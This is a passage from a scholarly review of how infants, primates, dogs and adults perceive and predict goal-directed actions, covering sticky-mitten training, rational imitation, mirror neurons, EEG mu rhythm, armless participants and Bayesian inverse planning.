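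Chimpanzees also differ from people in where they look when an action ends unexpectedly. In *Humans but Not Chimpanzees Vary Face-Scanning Patterns Depending on Contexts*, 14 people and six chimpanzees watched actions with expected or unexpected endings. The people looked back at the actor's face after an unexpected ending, but the chimpanzees did not. Perhaps chimpanzees judge an action by its result without considering what the actor intended, though they also looked at the faces less overall.

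### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

In the most direct test of whether monkeys are sensitive to efficiency, Rochat, Serra and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of social cognition*, showed macaques more and less efficient actions. Like infants, the monkeys looked longer at the less efficient ones, but only when the action was directed at a goal they could see and already knew. Rochat and colleagues conclude that monkeys detect how well an action suits a goal they know from experience, and regard this ability as the evolutionary forerunner of understanding intentions.

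In Gergely and Csibra's theory, observers use efficiency to identify an agent's goal, as infants seem to do when they watch the jumping ball. A defender of the teleological account might say that the monkeys lacked only knowledge of the goal, which an observer needs to work out the efficient action. But if macaques need to know the goal in advance, they can at most use efficiency to predict how an agent will reach it, not to infer the goal itself.

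Familiarity could matter because the animal has performed the action or has often watched it. The table sorts the main results by these two kinds of experience. Entries marked "probably" or "possibly" are guesses about the animals' histories.

| Animals and observed action | Can they perform it? | Have they often seen it? | Did they respond to the goal or to efficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant chimpanzees, a block crossing a wall on a screen | No matching body part | No | Yes, in four animals |
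| Three primate species, an elbow touch with full hands | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Macaques, an act with a visible, familiar goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Macaques, an act with an unusual goal or none | Varies | No | No |
| Rhesus monkeys, a human throw | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Dogs, grasping or kicking on film | No | Probably | No |
| Dogs, walking or driving up to an object | Yes | Yes | Yes |

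*The uniquely human capacity to throw evolved from a non-throwing primate* (Wood, Glynn and Hauser, 2007) reports that rhesus monkeys, which cannot throw hard and accurately, reacted to a human's throwing motion as a threat. They were sensitive to the speed and direction of the arm and to where the thrower was looking. If monkeys had to run their own motor program for an action to foresee its result, they should not have been able to anticipate the throw. But they might have learned what follows a raised arm, since they lived on an island with many researchers. Hauser was also the subject of the misconduct case, although the official findings do not mention this paper.

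Lonardo and colleagues favor motor experience as one explanation for their dogs' responses, since dogs cannot grasp or kick as people do. Gedai and colleagues staged a live approach, an action dogs perform every day, and found the opposite result, as motor simulation would predict. However, their dogs watched a real event rather than a film, and they responded the same way to a toy car as to a woman.

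None of the three explanations fits every row of the table. The block and throw results are hard to explain by motor simulation, the block and elbow results by learned regularities, and the results from Rochat's macaques by the efficiency principle. Each of these cases rests on a single experiment in the table, except the elbow test, which two of its own authors repeated, and a failure to replicate could remove any of them. Nor can anyone reconstruct what a monkey or a dog has done and seen over its lifetime. A cleaner comparison would give the observer practice at an action she could not perform before, without changing what she has watched. Researchers have tried to do this with infants.

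## Motor training and imitation in infants

Three-month-olds often see people pick things up, but they can't do it themselves. Most infants begin to reach for and grasp objects at four or five months. If people predict actions by running their own motor programs, an infant should expect others to reach efficiently only once she can reach for things herself.

Infants' understanding of jumping balls and sliding boxes does not rule out the motor account. These infants were at least six months old, so they may have learned what a goal is from their own reaching and then extended the idea to balls and boxes by analogy. Only infants who have never reached successfully can test this possibility. Comparing them with infants who can reach would not isolate the effect of reaching, because infants who can reach have usually also seen more. Experimenters therefore take infants who cannot reach and give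 some of them a substitute for the skill.

### Sticky mittens

In 2002, the psychologist Amy Needham and her colleagues introduced a substitute for grasping. They dressed infants in mittens covered with one side of Velcro and gave them toys covered with the other, so that a clumsy swat was enough to pick up a toy.

Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, used the mittens to test whether infants understand goals. Thirty infants played with a small teddy bear and a ball, first with bare hands for three minutes and then with sticky mittens for 200 seconds. They also took Woodward's test, in which two toys change places. Half played before the test and half after.

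Of the 15 infants who had played first, 11 looked longer when the person reached for the new toy than when she reached for the old toy in its new place. Only 4 of the 15 who had not yet played did so. Among those who played first, the preference was stronger in infants who had spent more time touching a toy with the mittens while looking at it (r = .57). This preference was not reliably related to how long they had looked at the toys or how they had handled them with bare hands.

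The comparison group had done nothing before the test, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect came from acting or from getting to know the toys. The infants who played first also looked longer at the first reach they saw, which suggests that playing made them more attentive. Sommerville and colleagues suggested that the infants might have learned what the mittens do to toys, which they should also be able to learn by watching someone else use them. Gerson and Woodward tested this in 2014 and found that matched observation did not help. They also found that trained infants attributed a goal to another person only if she wore the same kind of mitten and reached for the toys they had played with.

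### Efficiency after three minutes of practice

Woodward's test does not involve efficiency. Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-Person Action Experience Reveals Sensitivity to Action Efficiency in Prereaching Infants*, combined the mittens with the barrier test. One group of infants spent three minutes with a Velcro-covered ball and bear while wearing sticky mittens, a second group did the same in mittens without Velcro, and a third had no training. The infants then watched a person in a mitten reach in an arc over a barrier for the ball. The barrier's height varied, and the reach varied with it. After the barrier was removed, the person either made the same arched reach or reached straight for the ball.

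In two further groups, all the infants trained with sticky mittens, and the experimenters varied only the position of the barrier. The p-values come from tests of whether infants looked longer at one reach than the other.

| Training | Infants | Barrier during habituation | Reach that infants looked at longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens | 20 | In the way | Arched (p = .015) |
| Mittens without Velcro | 20 | In the way | Neither reliably (p = .156) |
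| None | 20 | In the way | Neither reliably (p = .276) |
| Sticky mittens | 26 | In the way | Arched (p = .002) |
| Sticky mittens | 26 | Beyond the ball | Neither (p = .663) |

Sticky mittens made a difference, since that group differed from both the plain-mittens group (p = .008) and the untrained group (p = .011). The last two rows show that the trained infants were not just drawn to arched reaches, although the comparison between those rows is barely significant (p = .045).

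The infants trained without a barrier, so they could not have learned from training that people reach around obstacles or reach directly once the obstacle is gone. The reach they watched was also unlike any they had practiced, so a direct match between the observed movement and their own motor program cannot explain the result. Skerry and colleagues conclude that the infants already had a general expectation that people act efficiently but couldn't apply it until they knew the person's goal.

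It is less certain what the training changed. The infants may have learned that a hand touching an object can carry it away, that people who stretch out an arm usually want an object, or that longer reaches take more effort. They may also have become more interested in reaching. Both mitten groups handled the same toys, and the main difference was that the toys stuck to only one group's mittens. Skerry and colleagues therefore lean toward the first explanation, that infants learned what a hand can do to an object, but they did not test it separately.

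### Whether the mittens teach reaching

If sticky mittens give infants a motor program for reaching, the infants should become better at reaching. The evidence for this is weak. Needham's infants trained for ten minutes a day over two weeks and then made seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five in an untrained group. In a later experiment, the trained infants spent 12% of the time reaching and grasping before training and 30% afterward, while infants who only watched went from 5% to 12%. The trained group was already reaching and grasping more before training, so some of its later lead may not be due to the mittens.

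Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed these and other studies and found little consistent support for an effect on reaching, but consistent effects on how infants perceive other people's actions. They count six studies as showing this effect on perception, though one, by Liu and colleagues, did not train any infants. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*, later assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to two weeks of sticky mittens, two weeks of watching or no training, and found that the mittens did not improve reaching.

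This makes it harder to argue that a few minutes with the mittens change perception by building a motor skill. A defender could reply that infants learn a motor program for swatting with a sticky mitten, which a test of bare-handed reaching would miss. The narrow transfer that Gerson and Woodward found fits this reply, but it fits equally well with infants having learned a fact about mittens and those particular toys.

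### Success without training

Liu and colleagues proposed in 2019 that untrained infants fail because grasping is hard to understand by sight. The fingers lift a ball with a force that nobody can see. A sticky mitten reduces grasping to a simpler event, in which a hand touches an object and has an immediate effect. If this proposal is right, infants should succeed without training when they see such an event.

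The team showed the barrier scene to 152 untrained infants, about three and a half months old on average. In some versions the person picked up the ball. In others she touched it with her fingertips, and it lit up and made a soft sound. They also edited the film so that her hand stopped two centimeters short of the ball, which lit up half a second later. The table shows how long infants looked at each reach after the barrier was gone.

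| What the infants saw | Infants | Arched reach | Straight reach | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand picks up the ball | 20 | 18.0 s | 16.8 s | .359 |
| Bare hand picks up the ball | 20 | 9.7 s | 8.0 s | .043 |
| Ball lights up when touched | 20 | 15.4 s | 12.4 s | < .001 |
| The same, but the barrier had stood beyond the ball | 20 | 8.8 s | 10.1 s | .032 |
| Ball lights up after a gap and a delay | 20 | 15.3 s | 16.4 s | .649 |
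| Repeat: lights up when touched | 26 | 12.2 s | 7.8 s | < .001 |
| Repeat: lights up after a gap and a delay | 26 | 11.4 s | 12.9 s | .567 |

The infants looked longer at the wasteful reach when the touch seemed to cause the light, and a preregistered replication found the same effect. When the gap and delay made the touch no longer seem to cause the light, the effect disappeared, though the ball still lit up. A liking for bright balls or arched movements cannot explain this pattern.

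The infants in the second row looked longer at the wasteful reach even though the person only picked up the ball. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that this looking preference grew as more of the hand became visible, from the mitten used by Skerry to a glove to a bare hand. Earlier experiments, which hid the hand in a mitten, may therefore have made untrained infants look less capable than they are.

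These infants could not reach over a barrier, and they had probably never seen a ball that lights up at a touch. Their success is hard to reconcile with the idea that infants must act themselves before they can expect others to act efficiently. However, three-month-olds do bump into things and bat them away, so a motor theorist could argue that they understood a touch better than a grasp because it is closer to their own abilities. This would explain why infants saw the ball as the person's goal, but not why they expected her path to change with the barrier.

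Liu and colleagues mention another interpretation, that infants may notice when the barrier vanishes from the path of a reach without expecting the reach to be efficient. This doesn't explain why six-month-olds look longer at the higher of two jumps over the same low barrier, but nobody has reported a similar result at three months.

### An ambiguous reach

Untrained three-month-olds also fail Woodward's test, even when the reach has a visible effect. Woo and colleagues showed 20 infants the standard version with toys that changed color when the person touched them, and the infants looked at each kind of reach for 22 seconds.

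Woo's team argues that the standard test doesn't show infants whether the person's goal is the toy or the place, because she always reaches for the same toy in the same place. Older infants probably assume that people reach for things because of what the things are. Three-month-olds may not assume this, in which case they would have no expectation about what she will reach for next, even if they think her reach has a goal.

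The next experiments therefore separated toy from place. Each had 24 infants, who watched at home over video calls.

- The person reached for one toy in two different places. When the toy then appeared in a third place, infants looked longer if he reached for the other toy (13.2 seconds, against 9.5 seconds for the same toy).
- The person reached to one place for two different toys. Infants then looked longer if he reached to a new place (13.2 seconds) than if he reached to the usual place for a new toy (7.3 seconds).
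- The place stayed the same, but at test the person sat elsewhere and reached along a new path. Infants still looked longer when he reached to the new place (15.0 against 9.3 seconds).
- The person looked away and let the back of his hand drop onto a toy. Infants looked equally long at the two events (11.4 and 11.6 seconds).

The last result suggests that the infants were not just noticing which toy a hand landed on. It does not show what made the difference, because the researchers changed the person's gaze, his movement and the part of the hand that touched the toy all at once. The sample is also smaller than the 117 infants given in the abstract, because the five groups add up to 116 and 21 infants were in both of the last two experiments.

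The infants learned from watching no more than 14 reaches, without acting themselves, which is important for motor theories. They also learned to expect a reach toward a place, which training with sticky mittens does not teach. But the experiments do not test efficiency or show how infants came to treat reaches as having goals.

### Pooling the two sets of results

The findings therefore seem to conflict, since mittens appear necessary in some experiments and unnecessary in others. In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida pooled individual infants' data from eight published and unpublished papers. They had 650 infants between two and four months old, in 30 groups, and dropped 31 whose results had an unusually strong influence.

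The pooled data on goals cover 18 groups and 386 infants. In the best-fitting statistical model, clear evidence about the person's goal, such as reaches for the same toy in several places, added 3.4 seconds to infants' preference for the unexpected reach (90% interval 0.6 to 6.5). Mitten training added 1.0 second (−1.0 to 3.1). The estimated probability of helping was about 98% for clear evidence and 83% for training. On these estimates, clear evidence about a person's goal helps infants more than training does, and untrained infants failed because the scenes they saw were ambiguous.

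Both estimates rest on a narrow set of studies. Only 60 infants saw an unambiguous goal, and 48 of them came from two of Woo's experiments, so the pooled result partly repeats Woo's. The 84 trained infants all came from Gerson and Woodward, and one of the three groups was tested on whether the training carried over to a new situation, which probably lowers the estimate. Sommerville's 30 infants are not included. When Liu and Almeida allowed for more variation between experiments and papers, every interval included zero, although the data favored the simpler model.

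The pooled data on efficiency come entirely from the 264 infants tested by Skerry and by Liu. Liu and colleagues had already combined these ten experiments in 2019 and found that infants look longer at wasteful reaches even without training, and that this difference is more robust if infants have either worn sticky mittens or seen an action with an obvious effect. Seeing a ball light up and feeling a toy stick to their hand could therefore both teach infants that hands change things when they touch them.

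### A motor program or evidence

Most of this evidence suggests that training gives infants information about causes and goals, which they can also get in other ways. Trained infants applied what they learned to new obstacles, their reaching did not reliably improve, and untrained infants succeeded when the scene made the effect or the goal clear.

The result that fits this conclusion least well is that matched watching does not replace acting. If infants only needed to learn that mittens pick up toys, watching someone else use them should have been enough. Acting may have held the infants' attention better or made the link between cause and effect clearer. Either explanation would give action a special role in learning without making a motor program necessary for prediction. An experiment that equalized attention between actors and watchers could test the first possibility.

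Motor skill may also matter more for fine details than for the path of a reach. In a study that Skerry and colleagues describe, twelve-month-olds noticed that a person was about to use the wrong grip for an object only if the infants could use a precision grip themselves. *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation* reports a similar pattern in preschoolers, who have trouble planning how to pick up a hammer to pound a peg. They did not distinguish efficient from inefficient ways of doing this on any measure, while adults did. Preschoolers and adults differ in more than their skill with hammers, so the comparison cannot show that skill is the cause. But it suggests that an early expectation of short paths does not extend to every kind of efficiency.

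### The lamp and the forehead

Imitation is another way to test whether infants judge efficiency, because an infant can copy either the goal of an action or the way someone achieved it. In 2002, Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed fourteen-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while others saw her do it while holding a blanket around her shoulders. When the infants later had the lamp themselves, 69% of those who had seen her hands free used their foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied.

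The researchers called this rational imitation, because the infants copied the odd method mainly when nothing had forced the adult to use it.

Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed a motor explanation. An infant who leans forward to touch a lamp with her forehead has to support herself with her hands on the table. The adult with free hands also had hers on the table, so infants could match her posture to a movement of their own. They could not do this with the adult who was holding the blanket. Paulus's team tested 95 fourteen-month-olds in five conditions that varied how well infants could match the posture and whether the action seemed efficient. They concluded that the match had more influence on imitation than the apparent efficiency.

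Miriam Beisert and colleagues (2012) offered an even simpler explanation. The odd sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket may distract infants from what she does with her head. When they changed how distracting the surroundings were in the two conditions, the results were the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, since the adult's reasons for using her head had not changed.

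The forehead press is also hard to explain on the teleological account, because an infant who wants the light on and cares about efficiency should use her hand whatever the adult did. Király, Csibra and Gergely argued in 2013 that infants treat some demonstrations as lessons. In their experiments, fourteen-month-olds copied an unfamiliar method only if the adult had addressed them while demonstrating it. On this view, an adult who addresses an infant signals that the method is worth learning, even if the infant can't see why it is needed.

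The posture explanation does not predict this difference, because the movement is the same whether or not the adult addresses the infant. The distraction explanation could account for it, since infants may watch more closely when someone talks to them. But the reply also implies that efficiency alone does not determine what infants copy. What they copy also depends on what they can do, what they notice and whether they think someone is teaching them, so the lamp task is a poor test of how they predict actions. A more direct test would have the woman put down the blanket and measure whether infants are surprised when she still uses her head.

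## Motor activity, brain imaging and people born without arms

Recordings of brain activity can show whether an infant's motor system is active while she watches someone else act, whereas training and imitation studies show only what infants do after practice or a demonstration. Direct matching and Csibra's action reconstruction both predict this activity, so the useful evidence concerns when it begins, what triggers it and whether people understand actions less well without it.

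### Mirror neurons

In the early 1990s, Rizzolatti and his colleagues recorded from single cells in the premotor cortex of macaques, a region that prepares movements. Some of these cells fired both when a monkey grasped an object and when it watched an experimenter do so. Researchers later found more of these cells, called mirror neurons, in the parietal cortex. Brain scans show activity in similar regions when people watch actions.

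According to the direct-matching hypothesis, an observer learns the goal of an action through mirror neurons. On Csibra's account, she works out the goal first, and the mirror neurons then use it to predict the movement. This lets her follow the action slightly ahead of time, as she must to take a cup from someone's hand or walk in step with a friend. She can also check her guess about the goal, because a movement that departs from the prediction suggests a different goal, or an object heavier than it looks.

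The two accounts differ in how closely the motor activity should match what the observer sees. Someone eating an apple is also grasping it, closing her fingers around it and contracting particular muscles. If mirror neurons copy movements before the observer has interpreted them, they should match the details of the movement whether or not she understands it. If Csibra is right, they should match the action only at the level at which she has understood it, and the details may differ. He cites several recordings from monkeys that fit his account better:

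- Mirror neurons did not respond when an experimenter mimed a grasp with no object there, although the hand moved in much the same way as in a real grasp.
- They responded when a hand reached behind a screen where the monkey knew there was food, but not when it knew there was none. The visible movement was the same.
- About 60% of mirror neurons match only loosely. A cell that fires when the monkey grasps with its hand may also fire when it sees someone grasp with the mouth.
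- After monkeys had watched people pick up food with sticks for two months, some of the cells that fired when they grasped food by hand also fired at the sight of the stick. The monkeys had never learned to use one.

Csibra also discusses an experiment by Leonardo Fogassi and colleagues (2005), in which monkeys watched a person grasp an object either to eat it or to put it in a container. Different cells fired in the two cases, even while the person was still grasping. Fogassi's team concluded that the cells help the monkey understand the person's intention. Csibra replies that if the two grasps looked the same, the monkey must have learned the intention from something else, such as the container. If the grasps differed slightly, as the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod suggested, the cells may have responded only to that difference. Either way, the experiment would not show that copying a movement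 reveals its goal.

Csibra makes a strong case that mirroring requires interpretation, but his argument does not show where in the brain the interpretation happens. A cell that fires only when there is food behind a screen must receive information about the food, and that information could come from other, unrecorded cells in the motor system. Between 19% and 41% of mirror neurons respond only to the kind of grip they help produce. Csibra can explain these cells too, since a monkey that has understood a familiar grasp would probably reconstruct it with the usual grip.

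Mirror neurons for grasping begin to fire hundreds of milliseconds before the observed hand touches the object. When people watched a wrist bend back and forth, the reflexes of their own matching muscles rose and fell in the same rhythm, but about 160 milliseconds ahead of the movement, whereas a simple copy would lag behind it. Repeatedly bending a wrist has no obvious goal, so the observers must have relied on the repetition. Motor activity can therefore precede an action without any reasoning about goals.

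### What the mu rhythm measures

Researchers cannot record single cells in healthy infants, so they record an electroencephalogram (EEG) from electrodes on the scalp. When an infant is still, the brain regions that control movement and sense the body produce a rhythm of roughly six to nine cycles per second, known as the mu rhythm or sensorimotor alpha. This rhythm weakens when she moves and often when she watches someone else move. Researchers interpret this weakening, called suppression, as a sign of motor activity.

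Suppression of the mu rhythm is an indirect measure of motor activity. The rhythm probably originates in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, and nobody knows how closely it follows activity in the regions that contain mirror neurons. A similar rhythm at the back of the head weakens when people look at something attentively, so researchers have to check that they are not recording that one instead. They measure suppression by comparing the rhythm's strength during an action with its strength during another period, and the result can depend on which period they choose. Even a clear drop does not show which movement the motor system is preparing or whether motor activity helps the infant predict anything.

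In *Predictive motor activation during action observation in human infants* (2009), Southgate, Johnson and colleagues used the mu rhythm to test whether motor activity follows or precedes an observed action. Fifteen nine-month-olds watched a puppet stage where the curtains opened on a small toy and, about a second later, a hand came through a side curtain, grasped the toy and took it away. Afterward, the infants reached for toys themselves so the researchers could identify the frequency at which each infant's rhythm weakened most.

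The rhythm weakened in the 400 milliseconds before the hand appeared, but the effect was reliable only on the left side of the head (p = .02). This early suppression was absent in the first three trials and present in the next three (p = .01 for the difference), so the sight of the toy or the opening curtain cannot explain it. There was also no movement yet for the infants to copy. They seem to have learned that a hand would come. This is evidence against the idea that seeing the movement triggers the motor activity, but the infants could still have relied on a learned regularity, since the same thing happened every time.

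In 2010, Southgate et al. tested whether motor activity also depends on the goal. They showed nine-month-olds only part of an action and found motor activity only when that part allowed the infants to infer a likely outcome. This result fits action reconstruction better than the first study's does, because the infants had to interpret what they saw before the activity appeared.

### Actions outside the infant's repertoire

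If motor activity reflects a match with the observer's own movements, it should not appear when she watches an action she cannot perform. *Motor Activation During the Prediction of Nonexecutable Actions in Infants* (Southgate and Begus, 2013) tested this with nine-month-olds, using agents such as a claw and an object that moved by itself. The infants' motor systems became active when the context suggested that an action was coming, even though no infant could perform it in the same way. The motor system may have substituted an action that the infants could perform, such as reaching, or it may help predict many kinds of events.

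Infants also accept movements that no human arm can make. Csibra describes an experiment in which Southgate's team showed infants of six to eight months a hand that reached past an obstacle for a ball. When a second obstacle blocked the way, the hand either pushed it aside first or went around both obstacles, bending the forearm into an S. Judging by their looking times, the infants found the impossible reach more consistent with what they had seen than the possible one, which took an extra step. Infants who had first watched an inefficient reach showed no such difference. The teleological account predicts this mistake for infants who know little about joints. A motor system limited to movements its own arm could make would not have generated the S-shaped reach.

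Walking offers another test, because infants see people walk every day long before they can walk themselves. In *Predictive action tracking without motor experience in 8-month-old infants*, de Klerk, Southgate and Csibra (2016) showed films of other infants' legs stepping on a treadmill to 24 infants who could not yet walk. A gray panel hid the legs for 0.4 seconds. The step then continued either from the correct point or from a point too early or too late in the movement, and after 0.6 seconds the picture froze. The frozen picture did not show whether the timing was right, so infants could notice an error only if they had kept track of the step while it was hidden.

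The infants looked longer after the wrong continuation when the legs were upright (p = .022) but not when the film was upside down (p = .836). De Klerk and colleagues conclude that infants can use what they have seen to follow a movement they have never made. However, a direct test of whether orientation made a difference was not significant (p = .144), so the contrast between the two orientations is less secure than it appears from the separate results. The infants noticed the errors in timing, but the experiment does not establish that they needed to know what walking looks like to do so.

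A study by Janny Stapel and colleagues (2016) seems to conflict with this result. Toddlers of 18 and 30 months correctly anticipated when walking and crawling children would reappear from behind a screen, while 14-month-olds, who had probably done little walking, did so only for crawlers. De Klerk and colleagues suggest that moving the eyes in time is harder than noticing a mistake afterward, as other comparisons of early looks and looking times also imply.

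De Klerk's team then recorded the mu rhythm of 16 other infants, none of whom could walk yet, as they watched the same films. At the part of the scalp where the rhythm responds to leg movements, it was weaker when the hidden legs were upright than when they were upside down (p = .008). But most of the difference came from a stronger rhythm during the upside-down films. With upright legs, the rhythm was not reliably weaker than in the comparison period, even when the researchers chose a different period. The researchers therefore drew no firm conclusions about whether the motor system helped the infants predict the steps.

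### How much the infant's own experience adds

Later writers have described these findings with less caution. In *Advances in understanding the perception-production link* (2025), Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff cite the walking study as evidence that infants show motor activity when they watch an action they cannot perform. Their review does not depend on that study, because it covers 25 years of research and includes several experiments that measured the mu rhythm in infants with different kinds of experience.

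| Age | What infants watched or heard | Their own experience | Mu suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 months | Films of infants crawling and walking | More crawling than walking | Stronger for crawling, especially in experienced crawlers |
| 8 and 14 months | A person using a precision grip | No 8-month-old used this grip in the laboratory | Present at both ages |
| 7 to 9 months | Films of infants walking, before and after treadmill practice | Practiced stepping | Stronger after practice, but unrelated to the number of steps taken |
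| 10 months | Sounds linked to two new actions | Practiced one action, watched the other | Stronger for the practiced action |
| 9 months | The sound of a toy that someone else had shaken | Only watched | Present |

The results in the first and fourth rows suggest that doing an action has an effect that watching it does not. Those in the second and fifth rows show motor activity without experience of doing the action. In the treadmill experiment, how closely infants had attended to a live video of their own legs predicted their later response, so they may have learned from seeing and feeling the same step together.

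Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff conclude that infants can process an action without having performed it, but that performing it still makes a difference. This seems a fair summary, although it is hard to test using the mu rhythm. Several studies found stronger mu suppression for familiar actions, while others, as de Klerk and colleagues note, found more motor activity for unfamiliar ones. Researchers can explain the first pattern by saying that familiar actions better match the infant's own movements, and the second by saying that unfamiliar actions are harder to predict. Unless they say in advance which pattern they expect, either one can seem to support a role for the motor system.

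Bakker, Daum and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of action perception at the onset of functional grasping* (2015), used a different EEG signal to study infants who were just learning to grasp. The infants saw an object appear in one of two places, then a grasping hand pointing toward or away from that place. In six-month-olds, a brain response 300 to 600 milliseconds after the hand appeared was larger when the hand pointed toward the object's place (p = .037). Four-month-olds showed no such difference. Among 24 five-month-olds, responses to the two hands differed only in the better graspers. Six-month-olds' responses did not differ when the hand used a precision grip, which infants usually master at about nine months.

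This is some of the best evidence that infants' perception of a grasp develops along with their own grasping, since the five-month-olds were of similar age but differed in skill. It is weaker evidence for motor simulation, because the difference appeared at electrodes over the back of the temporal lobes, not over the motor regions. Scalp recordings do not locate activity precisely, but this pattern gives no reason to think the infants were running a motor program. Better graspers have also seen more successful grasps, including their own, which might explain the difference.

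Training infants to make new movements also gives them new things to see. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring 12‐Month‐Old Infants’ Processing of Other People’s Manual Actions*, therefore tried to interfere with the motor system instead, as researchers had done with adults. For example, adults look later to the target of someone else's grasp when their own hands are tied.

In the infant experiment, 48 twelve-month-olds watched a woman reach toward a large and a small object with her hand already shaped for one of them. Each infant watched both with free hands and with fingers held to prevent a thumb grip. The better an infant's fine motor skills, as reported by parents, the more the restraint reduced looking at the object that matched the woman's grip (p = .017). The effect was strongest when the woman used a precision grip (p = .032).

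Past experience cannot explain this change, since it was the same in both conditions. The change suggests that infants who can grasp skillfully use that skill to predict from a hand's shape which object it will take. Skillful infants might also be more bothered by having their fingers held, and restraining a foot instead would help to test this. Either way, the experiment concerns the match between a grip and an object, where Csibra would expect the motor system to contribute. It does not test whether infants expect efficient action.

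The critical review *Human infants' perception and understanding of others' actions* (2025) concludes that it is still unclear whether infants map only human actions onto their own actions or non-human ones too. Most of the evidence suggests a difference between the two, but the review finds problems with the methods behind it.

### Odd actions in the adult brain

Adults can lie still in a scanner, so researchers can see more precisely which regions respond when an action makes little sense. *Investigating Action Understanding* (Brass, Schmitt and colleagues, 2007) adapted the forehead-and-lamp experiment for functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen changes as a sign of brain activity. The team included Gergely, who had helped design the original experiment.

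Fifteen adults in a brain scanner watched films of a woman doing ten everyday things in an odd way, such as switching on a light with her knee. In one version she carried a heavy stack of folders and had no free hand. In another she carried a single light folder, which she could easily have held in one hand, and in a third she carried nothing. A separate group rated how plausible the action was in each version. The people in the scanner only had to notice films that stopped before the movement ended, and were not asked to think about the woman's reasons.

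The movement was equally odd in all three versions, but the circumstances justified it only when the woman was carrying the stack. Brass and colleagues compared brain activity when her hands were empty with activity when they were full:

- The superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, responded more strongly when her hands were empty. The strongest responses were on the right side, in the middle and toward the back. Researchers associate this region with the perception of other people's movements.
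- A region at the front of the brain near the midline, which people use when they think about others' minds, showed the same pattern, but only under a more lenient statistical test.
- The inferior frontal gyrus, part of the presumed human mirror system, showed no difference (p = .79).

In the regions that responded, activity was intermediate when the woman carried one light folder. The experimenters also showed that the circumstances had a larger effect in the superior temporal sulcus than in the inferior frontal gyrus (p < .05). This is better evidence that the regions differ than a significant result in one and a nonsignificant result in the other. The busier scene cannot easily explain the effect of the circumstances, since the stack of folders gave people more to look at but produced the weaker response.

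The mirror system may still have been active. The comparison cancels out any activity common to all the films, and the knee movement was the same in each. The motor system may have followed the knee each time without contributing to the judgment of whether using it made sense. Fifteen people are also too few to rule out a small difference between the films. Brass and colleagues accept that the mirror system may be enough for recognizing familiar actions in their usual settings, and limit their claim to unusual actions.

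The experiment also cannot separate the teleological stance from the intentional stance. An adult who sees a woman with free hands press a switch with her knee may find the action inefficient or may wonder what she is thinking. Brass and colleagues attribute the brain activity to both kinds of reasoning. The response could also come from a search for an explanation after the movement had begun. Blood oxygen changes over several seconds, so the scans cannot show whether the observers had expected her to use her hand.

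### Observers who have never had hands

Even well-timed activity in the motor system does not show that people need it to understand actions. A better test is to study people who lack the relevant motor programs. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported eight experiments with a handful of people born with no arms or severely shortened ones, who could not have learned to perform ordinary arm and hand movements. If observers understand such movements by simulating them, these participants should have had trouble understanding them.

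Despite some variation between individuals, the participants perceived, anticipated, understood and remembered arm and hand actions as well as people with typical arms did. People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its actual position, except when the next position would be awkward for the body. Researchers had treated this pattern as a sign of motor simulation, but the participants showed it too. They must have learned the limits of arm movement by watching other people.

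Defenders of motor simulation could reply that people without arms simulate with other parts of the body. In 2007, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues scanned two people born without arms or hands and found that their mirror regions responded when they watched hand actions, including regions they used to achieve similar goals with their feet or mouths. This is consistent with a version of simulation, but not with direct matching, because a foot movement does not copy the movement of a hand. To match a hand action with a foot action that has the same goal, the observer must already have some idea of what the hand is doing, as Csibra argues.

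Defenders of motor simulation can also reply that a brain that develops without arms may find a different way to understand arm actions, so success in this group is weak evidence about how other people understand them. This is a fair objection to any study of people who developed unusually. But defenders who make it accept that motor simulation is not necessary for understanding arm actions, and they still have to show that people with arms rely on it.

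In 2023, Vannuscorps and Caramazza reported a limit to their earlier result. People born without upper limbs were worse at recognizing arm actions than leg actions when they saw only a few moving points of light, but not when the whole body was visible. The motor system may therefore help when there is little to see. In a 2022 review, Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur similarly concluded that mirror-neuron regions help people process basic features of an action, such as the type of grip, but not infer what the actor intends.

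Some evidence from brain stimulation is harder to fit into this division. In a study that Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff describe, magnetic pulses to the inferior frontal cortex disrupted adults' processing of new action goals as well as their recognition of grips. The shape of a hand often reveals which object it is about to take, so the pulses may have disrupted goal processing only by disrupting grip recognition. Repeating the experiment with goals that observers can work out only from the obstacles in a scene would show whether the motor regions contribute anything beyond recognizing grips.

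## Bayesian inverse planning as a model of adult goal inference

An infant can only look longer at one event than at another, but an adult can estimate that a man is twice as likely to be heading for the door as for the window, and revise that estimate with each step he takes. The efficiency principle, as Gergely and Csibra state it, identifies the efficient path to a goal, but it does not determine how confident an observer should be about the goal after one step, or what to conclude from a small detour. To compare the principle with adults' judgments in detail, researchers need a version that produces probabilities.

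Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT developed such a version, which they call inverse planning. The observer has a model of how an agent plans a series of actions given a goal, a starting point and obstacles. When she sees the actions but does not know the goal, she works backwards, considering how probable those actions would be under each possible goal and adjusting her confidence in each goal accordingly. Like Csibra and Gergely, Baker and his colleagues compare this to vision, which has to recover a scene from an image.

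### How the agent plans

The model describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices. In the mazes that Baker's team used, it has four parts:

- The state is everything that matters about the present situation: where the agent is and where the walls and objects are.
- The actions are staying put or moving to one of the eight neighboring squares, unless a wall is in the way.
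- Each action has a cost. A straight move costs 1 unit and a diagonal move costs √2, or about 1.41, because it covers more distance. Staying put also costs 1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.
- The goal is a state in which the costs stop.

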